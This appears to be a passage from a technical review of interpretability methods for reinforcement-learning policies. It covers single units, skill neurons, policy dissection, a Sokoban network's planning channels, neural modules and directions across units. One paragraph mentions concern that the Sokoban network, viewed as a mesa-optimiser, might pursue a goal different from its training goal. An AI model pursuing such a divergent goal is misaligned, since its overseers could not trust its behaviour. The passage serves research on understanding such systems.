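| 13 | Total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 60 | No ace and total of 20, or total of 21 against a 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

Unit 28 looks like a textbook case, since sticking on 17 or more is standard advice. With a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, its activation is 2.044. It therefore raises the estimate for sticking relative to hitting by

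2.044 × (0.371 − 0.157) ≈ 0.44.

When the researchers changed the total to 14, unit 28 became inactive and the agent hit. Turning off unit 28 alone would probably not make the agent hit on 20. Twelve of the thirteen card ranks take a total of 20 over the limit when the player has no flexible ace. With a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, hitting is worth at most about −0.85. Sticking has a positive value because only a dealer's 21 beats it. If the network's estimates are roughly right, the gap between the two actions is more than 0.85, so removing unit 28's contribution of 0.44 would not reverse the choice. Unit 28 has a clear role and correctly favours sticking, but in this state the other units must supply about half of the gap or more.

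High scores should also be compared with the score of a formula that is true in every state, which equals the fraction of states in which the unit is active. For a unit that is active 85 per cent of the time, this baseline is 0.85. Unit 6's score of 0.89 may be less impressive than the same score for unit 17, because unit 6's formula excludes only three possible totals, whereas unit 17's singles out particular dealer's cards.

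### Units whose activity goes with success

Another approach starts from the agent's performance. Networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones. In *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by finding the units that hold a skill, which they call "RL skill neurons", and protecting them while the agent learns something new.

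Their score compares two yes-or-no questions at every time step: whether the unit is above its own average, and whether the agent is doing better than its average. Acc is the fraction of steps on which the answers agree, and

score = max(Acc, 1 − Acc).

The second term raises the score of units whose activation is low when the agent does well. The researchers rank the units outside the last layer and select the top 20 per cent. During later training they multiply each selected unit's weight updates by 0.2 × (1 − score), so a unit with a score of 0.9 learns at 2 per cent of the normal speed. They also replay some stored experience from earlier tasks.

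The test used a simulated robot arm that learned two tasks in turn, pressing a button and opening a window, and then went through both again. Average success is the mean success rate on the tasks learned so far, and forgetting is the drop from the best earlier success rate.

| Method | Average success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Replay only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Slower learning in skill neurons only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
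| Both, with randomly chosen units | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Both, with skill neurons | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The comparison with random units is the most informative. Protecting the high-scoring units raised average success close to 1, while protecting a random selection left it almost the same as with replay alone. The score also beat random selection on two other pairs of tasks, by 0.90 to 0.78 and by 0.96 to 0.72, although each result rests on only three training runs. Some units clearly matter more than others for keeping a skill, and a simple score for each unit can find many of them.

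It is less clear that this supports explaining a policy by its single units. The robot-arm networks had three hidden layers of 768 units each, so a fifth of their hidden units is about 460. Lan and colleagues found that protecting fewer than 20 per cent worked less well, which they attribute to skills stored in the units left out. They selected the units one by one but measured the effect of protecting the whole group.

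The score itself measures only association. A unit that responds to the sight of an open window would score very highly on the window task even if it had no part in opening it. Two answers can also agree by chance. If the agent is succeeding on 90 per cent of steps and an unrelated unit is above its average on 90 per cent of steps, they will agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of steps.

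This agent also has an actor and a critic. Protecting units in the critic alone gave an average success of 0.85 on the button and window tasks, compared with 0.81 for the actor alone. Much of the benefit therefore comes from units outside the policy network, which further complicates explaining the policy.

### Driving a chosen unit

Changing a unit's activation directly tests whether the unit affects behaviour, not just whether the two are associated. Li, Peng and colleagues did this with trained robots and simulated cars in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022). They were inspired by the finding that electrically stimulating different places in a monkey's motor cortex produces different meaningful movements.

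Policy dissection first records every unit and a list of movement variables, such as speed and yaw rate, which is how fast the body turns left or right. It splits each recording into short overlapping stretches and calculates how much of the signal lies at each frequency. For every movement variable, it then picks the unit whose frequencies match most closely over time. The timing of the two signals gives the sign of the relation. If p is the average difference in phase between them, then

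ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π,

which is 1 when they rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposition. To increase the movement variable, the operator replaces the unit's activation with a number that has the same sign as ρ. The operator usually finds a suitable size by trying different values.

A two-legged robot called Cassie had learned only to walk forwards in simulation, but the operators could make it crouch, jump and do a back flip. A simulated four-legged robot that could not sense its surroundings travelled 6.55 units of distance on an obstacle course, and 16.94 when a person steered it through its units. A robot trained with vision on that course travelled 18.64. In unfamiliar traffic, a driving policy's success rate rose from 75 to 95 per cent when people could activate its units, and they intervened for fewer than three time steps per drive on average.

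A single unit can control a single quantity, but a complex manoeuvre needs a combination of units. Policy dissection assigns one unit to each movement variable. Driving the yaw unit alone kept a walking robot on a target heading about as precisely as the robot's own steering input did. A back flip took at least three units, for height, pitch and knee force. If the knees pushed unequally, the operator might have to drive a fourth to stop the robot rolling sideways. These results don't show whether the units in such a combination interact or their effects just add up.

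The method also assumes the pairing of one unit with one variable, since the search always returns the single best match, even if fifty other units match almost as well. Li and colleagues show that driving the chosen unit is enough to change the movement, but the policy may normally produce the same movement through many units at once. Driving other units equally hard would show how unusual the chosen units' effect is, and switching the chosen units off would show whether the robot needs them to turn.

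An explanation of a policy should cover how it decides when to turn, but when a person steers the robot from a keyboard, the person makes that decision. The rest of the network keeps the robot on its feet, and steering through single units explains little about how the network does that.

### Circuits small enough to audit

Another way to make single units readable is to use very few of them. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) borrowed the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* move forwards or backwards when something taps its dish. They kept the wiring and trained the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells for other control tasks. In the cart-pole task, for example, two sensory cells respond to the pole leaning in opposite directions, and two output cells push the cart in opposite directions.

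Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, tested a version with 11 cells and 28 connections. Its return on a pendulum task averaged 866 over ten runs, including failures, compared with 138 for randomly wired circuits of the same size. They also trained the circuit in simulation to park a wheeled robot, transferred it to a real robot, and examined it cell by cell. AVA was highly active in right turns, and AVB in left turns.

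This kind of audit is impossible with thousands of units, and it is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had connected AVA to the output for turning right and AVB to the output for turning left, so their design determined much of the result before training began. They also judged each cell's contribution by whether its activity usually rose and fell with an output cell's, which is a form of correlation.

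Even in this tiny circuit, some cells had no fixed role by that measure. Three cells rose and fell with the output for right turns and three moved in the opposite direction, but AVB and another cell, DVA, switched between these patterns during the drive. In the worm itself, the direction of movement depends on which of AVA and AVB is more active, so explaining it already requires comparing two cells.

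Small circuits may also be readable simply because they are small. Hasani and colleagues had to add layers before and after the circuit for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 observations and six outputs. Those layers mix the observations into two numbers, so a sensory cell no longer represents a definite quantity such as the lean of a pole. A readable network that nobody designed to be readable, such as one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, would be stronger evidence for the single-unit view.

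### Measuring how cleanly units track behaviours

Examples of readable units don't show how typical such units are. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, tried to measure this for whole networks. They summarise each unit's response in short rules, as the lane-following study in the previous section did, and read these rules off a decision tree that predicts the unit's activation from the robot's state. They treat each rule, such as "the pole is left of upright and swinging clockwise", as one behaviour.

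They then calculate three measures. The first is how much a unit's activation varies while one behaviour is under way, where less is better. Modularity is high when each unit carries information about one behaviour and little about the others. The mutual information gap compares the two most informative units for each behaviour:

gap = (information from the best unit − information from the second best) / total uncertainty about the behaviour

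This leaves out a correction for overlapping behaviours. The gap would be 1 if one unit revealed completely whether the behaviour was occurring and no other unit revealed anything about it, and it is 0 when two units are equally informative.

In ordinary fully connected networks, the average gap was 0.30 for balancing a pendulum, 0.18 for HalfCheetah and 0.14 for steering a car from camera images. The largest gap on the driving task was 0.39, from a sparsely connected design related to the worm circuits. These values are far below what one unit per behaviour would give. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that many units share each behaviour, because the gap is also small when no unit is very informative. Modularity was above 0.9 for every type of network, but high values are easy to reach because it averages over many behaviours that have little to do with a given unit.

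Some individual units were easy to interpret. In one HalfCheetah network, unit 7 followed the phases of the running cycle, while unit 3 peaked when the robot was about to trip or flip forwards. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such units to detect failures, which would be useful even if the units play no part in preventing a fall.

The measures also favour single units, because the list of behaviours comes from trees fitted to those units. A behaviour that appears only in the combined activity of several units might be missing from the list. An independent list, such as phases of the running cycle labelled from video, would allow a fairer comparison between single units and combinations.

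## A Sokoban-playing network read one channel at a time

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled board until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to look many moves ahead. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that plays the game well and recovered an unusually large part of its algorithm, although nobody had designed the network to be readable.

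### The game and the network

Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 board, and the outer ring of squares is always wall. The agent moves up, down, left or right at each step. It gets a reward of 10 for solving the level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and the board passes through all three layers three times before every move. Each channel is a grid with one unit for each square of the board, so the 96 channels contain 9,600 units. The network is recurrent, so the channels carry information from pass to pass and from move to move.

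A 3 by 3 grid of weights, called a kernel, connects one channel to another, and the layer applies the same kernel at every square. All the units in a channel therefore compute the same function, each for its own square. A signal can travel at most one square each time it goes through a layer, except through a shortcut that sends a summary of each channel to the whole board.

The designers gave the network no rules of the game and no search procedure, but it solves more levels when it has more time. It solves 42.8 per cent of a set of hard levels normally, and 49.7 per cent when it processes the opening position for six extra steps before moving.

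### Reading the plan with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations at that square and predicted either one of the four directions or "never".

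These probes did far better than probes that received the raw board. When the researchers drew the probes' answers for the whole board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They called this set of future moves the agent's plan. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares to the probes' input hardly improved the results, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

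They then tried to change the plan. They built two sets of 200 levels, each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Every level had a short route and a long one, for the agent in one set and for a box in the other, and the agent normally chose the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Adding random weights of similar size worked in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

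These experiments show that the network contains a plan and acts on it, but not how it arrives at the plan. Bush and colleagues looked at the decoded arrows pass by pass and saw routes growing from the boxes and from the targets at the same time. They concluded that the network does something like bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used much the same kind of probe to decode similar plans from their own network, but reached a different view of the algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not generate several plans and pick the best, because they could find no stored value for each plan.

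### Path channels

In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues went back to the 2024 network and inspected all 96 channels by hand. They could read much of the plan from single channels, without a probe to combine them. A strong activation in a "box-down" channel at some square means the agent will push a box down from that square. The researchers first had to correct for some channels using strongly negative values instead of positive ones, and for many channels' grids being offset from the real board by a square or two.

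| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A square from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | A square from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
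| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about fifty steps ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. If the first box will go right and the second down, a short-term channel holds "right" and a long-term channel holds "down" until the first box has passed.

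To find out where the network stores its plan between moves, the researchers reset the memory of some channels, replacing their activations with those the network would have had if the previous observation were the first it had received. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while resetting the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Resetting 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels reset.

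They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for the probes from 2024. The figures for agent movement were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers say the scores for agent movement are lower because these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap for agent movement supports this. The gap for box movement is too small to be strong evidence, since the error ranges (±2.1 and ±2.5) overlap. The two sets of tests may also have differed in difficulty, because the 2024 paper took its test positions from hard levels and the 2025 paper used medium ones unless otherwise stated.

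The labels only partly describe the channels. To check them, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's actual future moves. The predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.48 for combined path channels. The correlation for unlabelled channels was 0.40, so they do not differ sharply from the channels with a known role. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because their simple model could not capture plans that the network considers and drops, or activations that build up gradually.

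### How the channels build a plan

The kernels between the channels show how the network makes the plan, and they work like this:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board detect the boxes, the targets and the agent, and place the first activations in the path channels around them.
2. **Extending.** Further kernels connect each direction's channels to one another, shifted by one square. If the box-down channel is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the square below as well, because that is where the box would be after the push. Another kernel works backwards from the target and activates the square above.
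3. **Turning.** Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction's channels to another's, so that a path going down can continue to the right. Since the straight kernels are stronger, a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.
4. **Stopping.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which keep the path from growing through them. Paths also stop when they reach a target.
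5. **Pruning.** The extending kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones. A dead end therefore weakens the squares that led to it, one after another.
6. **Choosing.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another. The strongest direction suppresses the rest.

A revised version of the study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), describes the extending kernels as part of a learned transition model, a model of how each move changes the position. Other kernels then turn the plan into an action. They copy a box's path into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box it pushes. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's square.

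The researchers tested several of these steps separately. To test the choice between paths, they used a level where going down then right and going right then down were equally good. Both routes appeared at once, and within two moves "down" had suppressed "right". When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The researchers tested the pruning on a larger, 20-by-20-square level. The path growing backwards from the target came to a fork, went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activation from that wall then spread back along the path until the plan switched to the other branch at the fork, which joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went through the wall.

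They repeated this on 512 levels, at squares where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also have other sources, such as competition between directions.

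### Larger levels

An account of a mechanism should predict where the mechanism will fail. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues had found that it could solve long zig-zag corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 but none on larger boards, however much extra time it had. (To run it on larger boards, they had to replace its output layer, which accepts only the original size, with a small probe that reads out the next action.) It failed because the activation in its path channels faded as the path grew longer. On a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end, the activation died out after 10 to 15 squares.

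The researchers therefore multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2. The network then solved the 40 by 40 level and zig-zags of up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

A simplified calculation shows why the factor matters so much. If each extension passes on 80 per cent of the activation, about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰) is left after 20 squares. With weights 1.2 times as large, each extension passes on 96 per cent, and 44 per cent is left after 20 squares. With weights 1.4 times as large, each extension passes on 112 per cent, so the activation grows at every square and a wrong path becomes hard to suppress.

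This is good evidence for the account, because the researchers worked out what to change from the fading path. The evidence is less specific than it could be, since they scaled all the kernels that update the network's memory. Scaling only the path channels' kernels did not work as well.

### What single channels leave out

The path channels support the single-unit view in one respect, because a unit's role can be stated in a sentence. For example, a unit in a box-down channel marks that the agent will push a box down from a particular square. But the network's design makes the units much easier to understand. The same kernels apply everywhere, so anyone who understands a channel at one square understands it at the other 99. In a fully connected layer of 9,600 units, each unit would have to be interpreted separately.

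A channel is also a grid of 100 units. A route is a chain of active units, usually spread over several channels, so no single unit holds a route. Each direction is also represented by several channels, with six for pushing a box down and three for pushing it up. The intervention scores are for whole groups of channels, so they do not show how much the agent depends on any one channel.

Forming the plan also involves interaction between units, not just a summed code. While the short-term "right" channel is active at a square, the long-term "down" channel has little effect on the short-term "down" channel there. Once the box has moved right, this block ends and the "down" activation passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one. Someone who knew what all three channels stood for would still have to look at the connections between them to learn this.

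The network's tendency to take short routes is another case where reading a representation does not explain the computation. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels do not represent a route's length, although each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The network normally takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. In one level, the researchers gave the network two partly finished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each missing two squares, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares instead, it chose the shorter one.

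The researchers care about this because they regard the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They worry that such a system's goal may differ from the one it was trained on. Here the difference is harmless, but a list of what each channel represents would not have revealed it.

Reading the plan also seems to be the easier task for AI agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues had asked, but not their results. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.3 of the 11 main findings. They did best on the findings from probes and never found that the network plans in both directions.

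The human explanation also has gaps. The average of the extending kernels shows the pattern described above, but most of the individual box-down kernels the researchers plotted do not, so the mechanism is itself spread over many connections. They analysed only one network in full, though they found the competition between directions in four others trained from different random starting points. They also cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

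## The case for groups of units that work together

Taufeeque and colleagues could identify what a single channel in the Sokoban network marked, but they intervened on whole groups of channels. Supporters of the group view look for densely interconnected modules, each with its own function, so that they can explain a network in terms of a few parts instead of thousands of units.

The idea goes back to 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that brain cells that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections and form a "cell assembly", in which activity in one part tends to excite the rest. Hebb expected one cell to take part in several assemblies, whereas the usual methods for dividing artificial networks into groups put each unit in exactly one. A policy network without memory can't contain a cell assembly in the full sense, because the units within a layer aren't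 connected to one another. A module in such a network is more like a pathway from certain inputs to certain actions.

### Training a policy to form modules

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained policies to form modules in three small grid worlds, then located the modules automatically and tested what they did. In the key task, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 by 4 grid. In the obstacle task, it must reach a goal on a 4 by 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles, and a 3D version uses a 3 by 3 by 2 grid. The agent observes where objects are relative to itself. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return is also its success rate. The policy network has two hidden layers of 32 units.

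The method gives every unit a position on a plane. The layers lie a distance of 1 apart, and the units of each layer are spread evenly across a width of 1. Training then adds a penalty for long connections:

cost = λ × sum over all connections of log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1),

where w is the connection's weight, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and d is the connection's length:

d = √((x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)²).

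The paper prints a plus sign between the two y values, which must be a misprint, because only a minus sign produces the lengths between 1 and √2 given in its appendix. The penalty multiplies the weight of a connection that runs straight ahead by 0.05, and that of the longest possible connection by about 0.46. The penalty on a small weight is therefore about nine times as large if the connection crosses the whole width of the network. The logarithm also makes the penalty on one large weight smaller than the combined penalty on two weights half its size, which favours a few strong connections.

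The starting positions are arbitrary, so a useful connection might be heavily penalised only because its two units start far apart. To correct this, the algorithm regularly takes the ten most strongly connected units in each layer and swaps each with whichever unit in the layer reduces the penalty most. A swap changes the penalty but not what the network computes. Training of this kind encourages neighbouring units to work together, whereas nothing in particular did so in the 2020 cart-pole study.

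Finally, the researchers delete every connection weaker than 1 per cent of the strongest in its layer, remove weakly connected units by a similar rule, and train what is left without the penalty.

### Finding the modules

The usual measure of how well a network divides into groups is its modularity, Q:

Q = (1/2m) × sum of (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m) over all pairs i, j in the same group.

A_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, k_i is the total strength of unit i's connections, and m is the total strength of all connections in the network. The subtracted term is the expected strength if the connections were random but each unit kept its total. For example, suppose six units form two triangles joined by a single connection, which makes seven connections of equal strength. Each triangle contains 3/7 of the connections, compared with the 1/4 expected by chance, so treating the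 triangles as two groups gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six units in one group gives Q = 0.

The Louvain algorithm searches for a grouping with a high Q. It starts with every unit in its own group and moves units one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises Q most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single unit and repeats the process.

This works poorly on layered networks. Q's chance baseline allows a connection between any two units, but in these networks only units in neighbouring layers can be connected. A pathway through several layers therefore looks sparse, and the algorithm splits it into separate groups. Inputs that connect to many first-layer units also tend to pull unrelated units into one group. Soligo and colleagues therefore grouped the other units first, then added each input to the group it connects to most strongly. To rejoin split pathways,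 they merged groups according to two further measures.

The first measure is isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it:

isolation = internal weights / (internal weights + weights that cross the module's boundary).

They average this over all modules. The second is correlation alignment, which compares the modules with groups found in a different way. The researchers calculate the correlation between the activations of every pair of units, run Louvain on these correlations, and measure the agreement between the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. Let S be the number of pairs of units that share a group in the weight-based grouping, F the number that share one in the correlation-based grouping, N the number that share one in both, and T the number of all pairs. The standard index is

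(N − SF/T) / ((S + F)/2 − SF/T),

which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. The formula in the paper is different and would divide by zero for identical groupings. It could not have produced the positive scores that the paper reports, so this too is probably only a misprint.

The algorithm merges whichever neighbouring modules most increase the sum of isolation and alignment, and stops when no merger increases it. Compared with standard Louvain, merging raised average isolation from 0.72 to 0.89 and average alignment from 0.31 to 0.65, both on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the sum could not have fallen, because the algorithm only accepts mergers that increase it, so better evidence has to come from what the modules do.

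### One module for each axis

As the penalty increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. In the 3D task, separate modules controlled moves left and right, up and down, and forward and back. The split appeared first in the later layers. In the obstacle tasks, the modules eventually became fully independent, but in the key task both kept using the input that identifies the correct key, which the agent needs to move along either axis.

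When modules emerged, the return had dropped by 11.4 per cent in the obstacle task, 12.5 per cent in its 3D version and only 0.8 per cent in the key task. One likely reason for the larger drops is that avoiding obstacles requires combining positions on different axes. An obstacle blocks a move to the right only if it is one square to the right and in the agent's row, and a module that receives only left-right positions has no information about the row. Under stronger penalties, the networks in the obstacle tasks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, so the penalty produced modules partly by making the policy simpler and worse.

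A policy can be split into modules without losing performance. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) built policies from units that send brief pulses, with a separate group of units for each action. These policies beat a network without feedback connections on cart-pole and a lunar lander task, and matched it on a third task. But the modular networks also had feedback connections, which may account for the gain. On the lander task, separating the groups more strictly made no difference.

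### Changing a module's weights

To test what the modules do, Soligo and colleagues changed one module at a time and ran 10,000 episodes. They either set all of the module's weights to −50, which was meant to disable it, or reversed the sign of each weight. The table shows the share of all moves along the module's own axis, and the return.

| Network and module | Share of moves: normal | Set to −50 | Reversed | Return: set to −50 | Reversed |
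|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles (normal return 0.77): forward/back | 36% | 6% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 3D obstacles: left/right | 43% | 6% | 97% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 3D obstacles: up/down | 21% | 6% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Key task, strong penalty (0.94): up/down | 51% | 2% | 99% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Key task, strong penalty: left/right | 49% | 3% | 99% | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Key task, weak penalty (0.99): up/down | 50% | 5% | 78% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
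| Key task, weak penalty: left/right | 50% | 28% | 18% | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Under a strong penalty, disabling a module nearly stops movement along its axis, and reversing it makes the agent move along that axis almost constantly and usually fail. The left/right module is much less distinct under a weak penalty.

The drop in moves is weaker evidence than it looks, because a module includes the outputs for its own actions. Setting the weights into those outputs to −50 can suppress the actions directly, whatever the hidden units represent. The researchers also did not compare the modules with random sets of weights of the same size.

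They argue that the remaining modules still make sensible decisions, because the proportion of moves that ended in failure in the obstacle tasks did not rise. This proportion is misleading because the episodes became much longer. The published frequencies imply that disabling the forward/back module lengthened the average episode from about 2.6 moves to 25 and raised the share of episodes ending in failure from 23 to 60 per cent.

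The returns support their argument better. The 3D world is at most three squares long in any direction, so between a third and a half of randomly placed goals already share the agent's position on a given axis. Returns of 0.40 to 0.53 are therefore about what would be expected if the agent could no longer navigate along one axis but the other two modules kept working.

They also trained an agent to play Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis, and found a single module. The pruned network was small enough for them to see that the policy relied heavily on the opponent's position. The opponent always follows the ball, so this works until the agent meets an opponent that plays differently. Retraining without that input solved the problem with little loss in performance. This is a practical success for small networks, but it did not depend on dividing the policy into modules.

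### Policies trained without the penalty

Modules that appear because of a special penalty don't show that ordinary policies have them. Research outside reinforcement learning suggests that many networks lack them. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that ordinary training tends to find non-modular solutions even when the task divides into parts. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) reports that the parts serving each task stayed large and diffuse unless a penalty favoured sparse connections.

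Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, looked for groups in taxi-driving and room-cleaning agents trained without such a penalty. They correlated the activations of all units and applied Louvain. Q was between 0.23 and 0.37, which is hard to interpret without a comparison, since a search for the highest Q finds a positive value even in a random network. One of the taxi results is based on only 12 states. The groups hardly changed with the situation. For example, those in critical states, where the choice of action matters most, overlapped by about 93 per cent with those in other states. The groups may therefore be stable parts of the network, but there is no sign that different groups handle different situations. Gross and Spieker did not remove any group to see what it did.

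The best evidence for groups in ordinary policies comes from robots that learned several behaviours in turn. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot trained repeatedly to walk, turn on the spot and hop. The researchers grouped units whose activations were correlated and tracked the groups as the behaviour changed. The largest group changed much less than the rest of the network, and grew to about 80 of the 150 units in the first hidden layer and about 30 in the second. In robots that learned only to walk, the largest group stayed small and was barely more stable than the other units.

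They also found that when the robot learned a new behaviour, freezing the stable group's weights preserved performance better than freezing an equally large set of other units, and damaging the stable group did more harm. They call the group a minimal "self" because it persists while the behaviour changes and the body stays the same. A simpler explanation is that the group contains general features useful for all three behaviours. The tests also don't show whether the units depend on one another, since units that were each important separately would give the same results.

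This suggests that variety in training may produce groups without a special penalty. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* supports this, reporting that recurrent networks become more modular when they learn several tasks instead of one. But Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, found almost no separation by task. They studied agents that learned to find several kinds of object, with an input specifying which one to look for. For each task, they searched for the connections needed to reproduce the full network's estimates. All tasks shared 97 to 98 per cent of the connections in use, and only about 1.5 per cent belonged to a single task. Most of those came directly from the input that specified the task. The tasks were very similar, so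 this does not rule out modules that all of them share, such as one for each axis of movement.

Groups can also form within a single task. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks of 250 units to judge one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. They sorted the units into four groups by when they were active: when the relevant signal was positive, when it was negative, whenever there was a signal, or never. Units that responded to the same sign excited one another and inhibited units that responded to the opposite sign. The researchers had not used the connections to define the groups, so this pattern of connections is good evidence that the groups are real. But they assigned every unit to the closest of four ideal activity patterns, however poor the match, and did not remove any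 group to test its function.

### Correlation, connections and function

Correlated activity is weak evidence that units work together. Two units that both track the pole's lean are highly correlated even if only one of them affects the action. Correlations also depend on the agent's experience. If the goal is usually up and to the right, units for the two axes will tend to be active together, even if they belong to separate modules. *Growing Brains* (2023) makes a similar point about recurrent networks, where groups defined by activity can form and dissolve as the input changes.

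Dense connections are also not enough to give a group of units its own function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks out of separate modules and found that the modules generally did not take on separate functions unless the separation was extreme. This may be why the grid-world modules had such distinct roles only under a strong penalty.

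The group view also assumes that a function belongs to a particular set of units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, they looked for a separate group of units for each task whose removal would harm only that task, and scored how cleanly the removals separated the two. Networks whose units used softplus, a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs, scored 0.59. Networks that used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, scored 0.00, and a more thorough search for groups raised this only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues instead removed sets of directions across the tanh units, the score rose to 0.37. The tanh networks therefore also used partly separate activity for the two tasks, but it could not be isolated by selecting units.

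## The case for directions that run across many units

In the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, removing directions separated two tasks better than removing units did. On the direction view, this is the usual situation because single units are mixtures.

The value of a direction d at a time step is a weighted sum of the activations, with one coefficient for each unit:

d · h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ.

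When a network computes its action as h1 − h2, for example, the direction d has coefficients 1 and −1, and the value along it is the action. To raise the value, an experimenter adds a positive multiple of d to the activations. A single unit is also a direction, with one coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. The two views therefore differ on whether the meaningful directions tend to line up with single units.

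Nonlinear functions give units a special role in only some parts of a network. Many recent robot policies are transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts directly on the separate coordinates of this total, so there is less reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something.

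### More quantities than units

The main argument for directions comes from superposition. A layer of n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If a network has to represent more than n quantities in that layer, some of their directions must overlap, and each unit will usually contribute to several. The overlap causes errors when quantities occur together, but this matters little if each quantity is rare.

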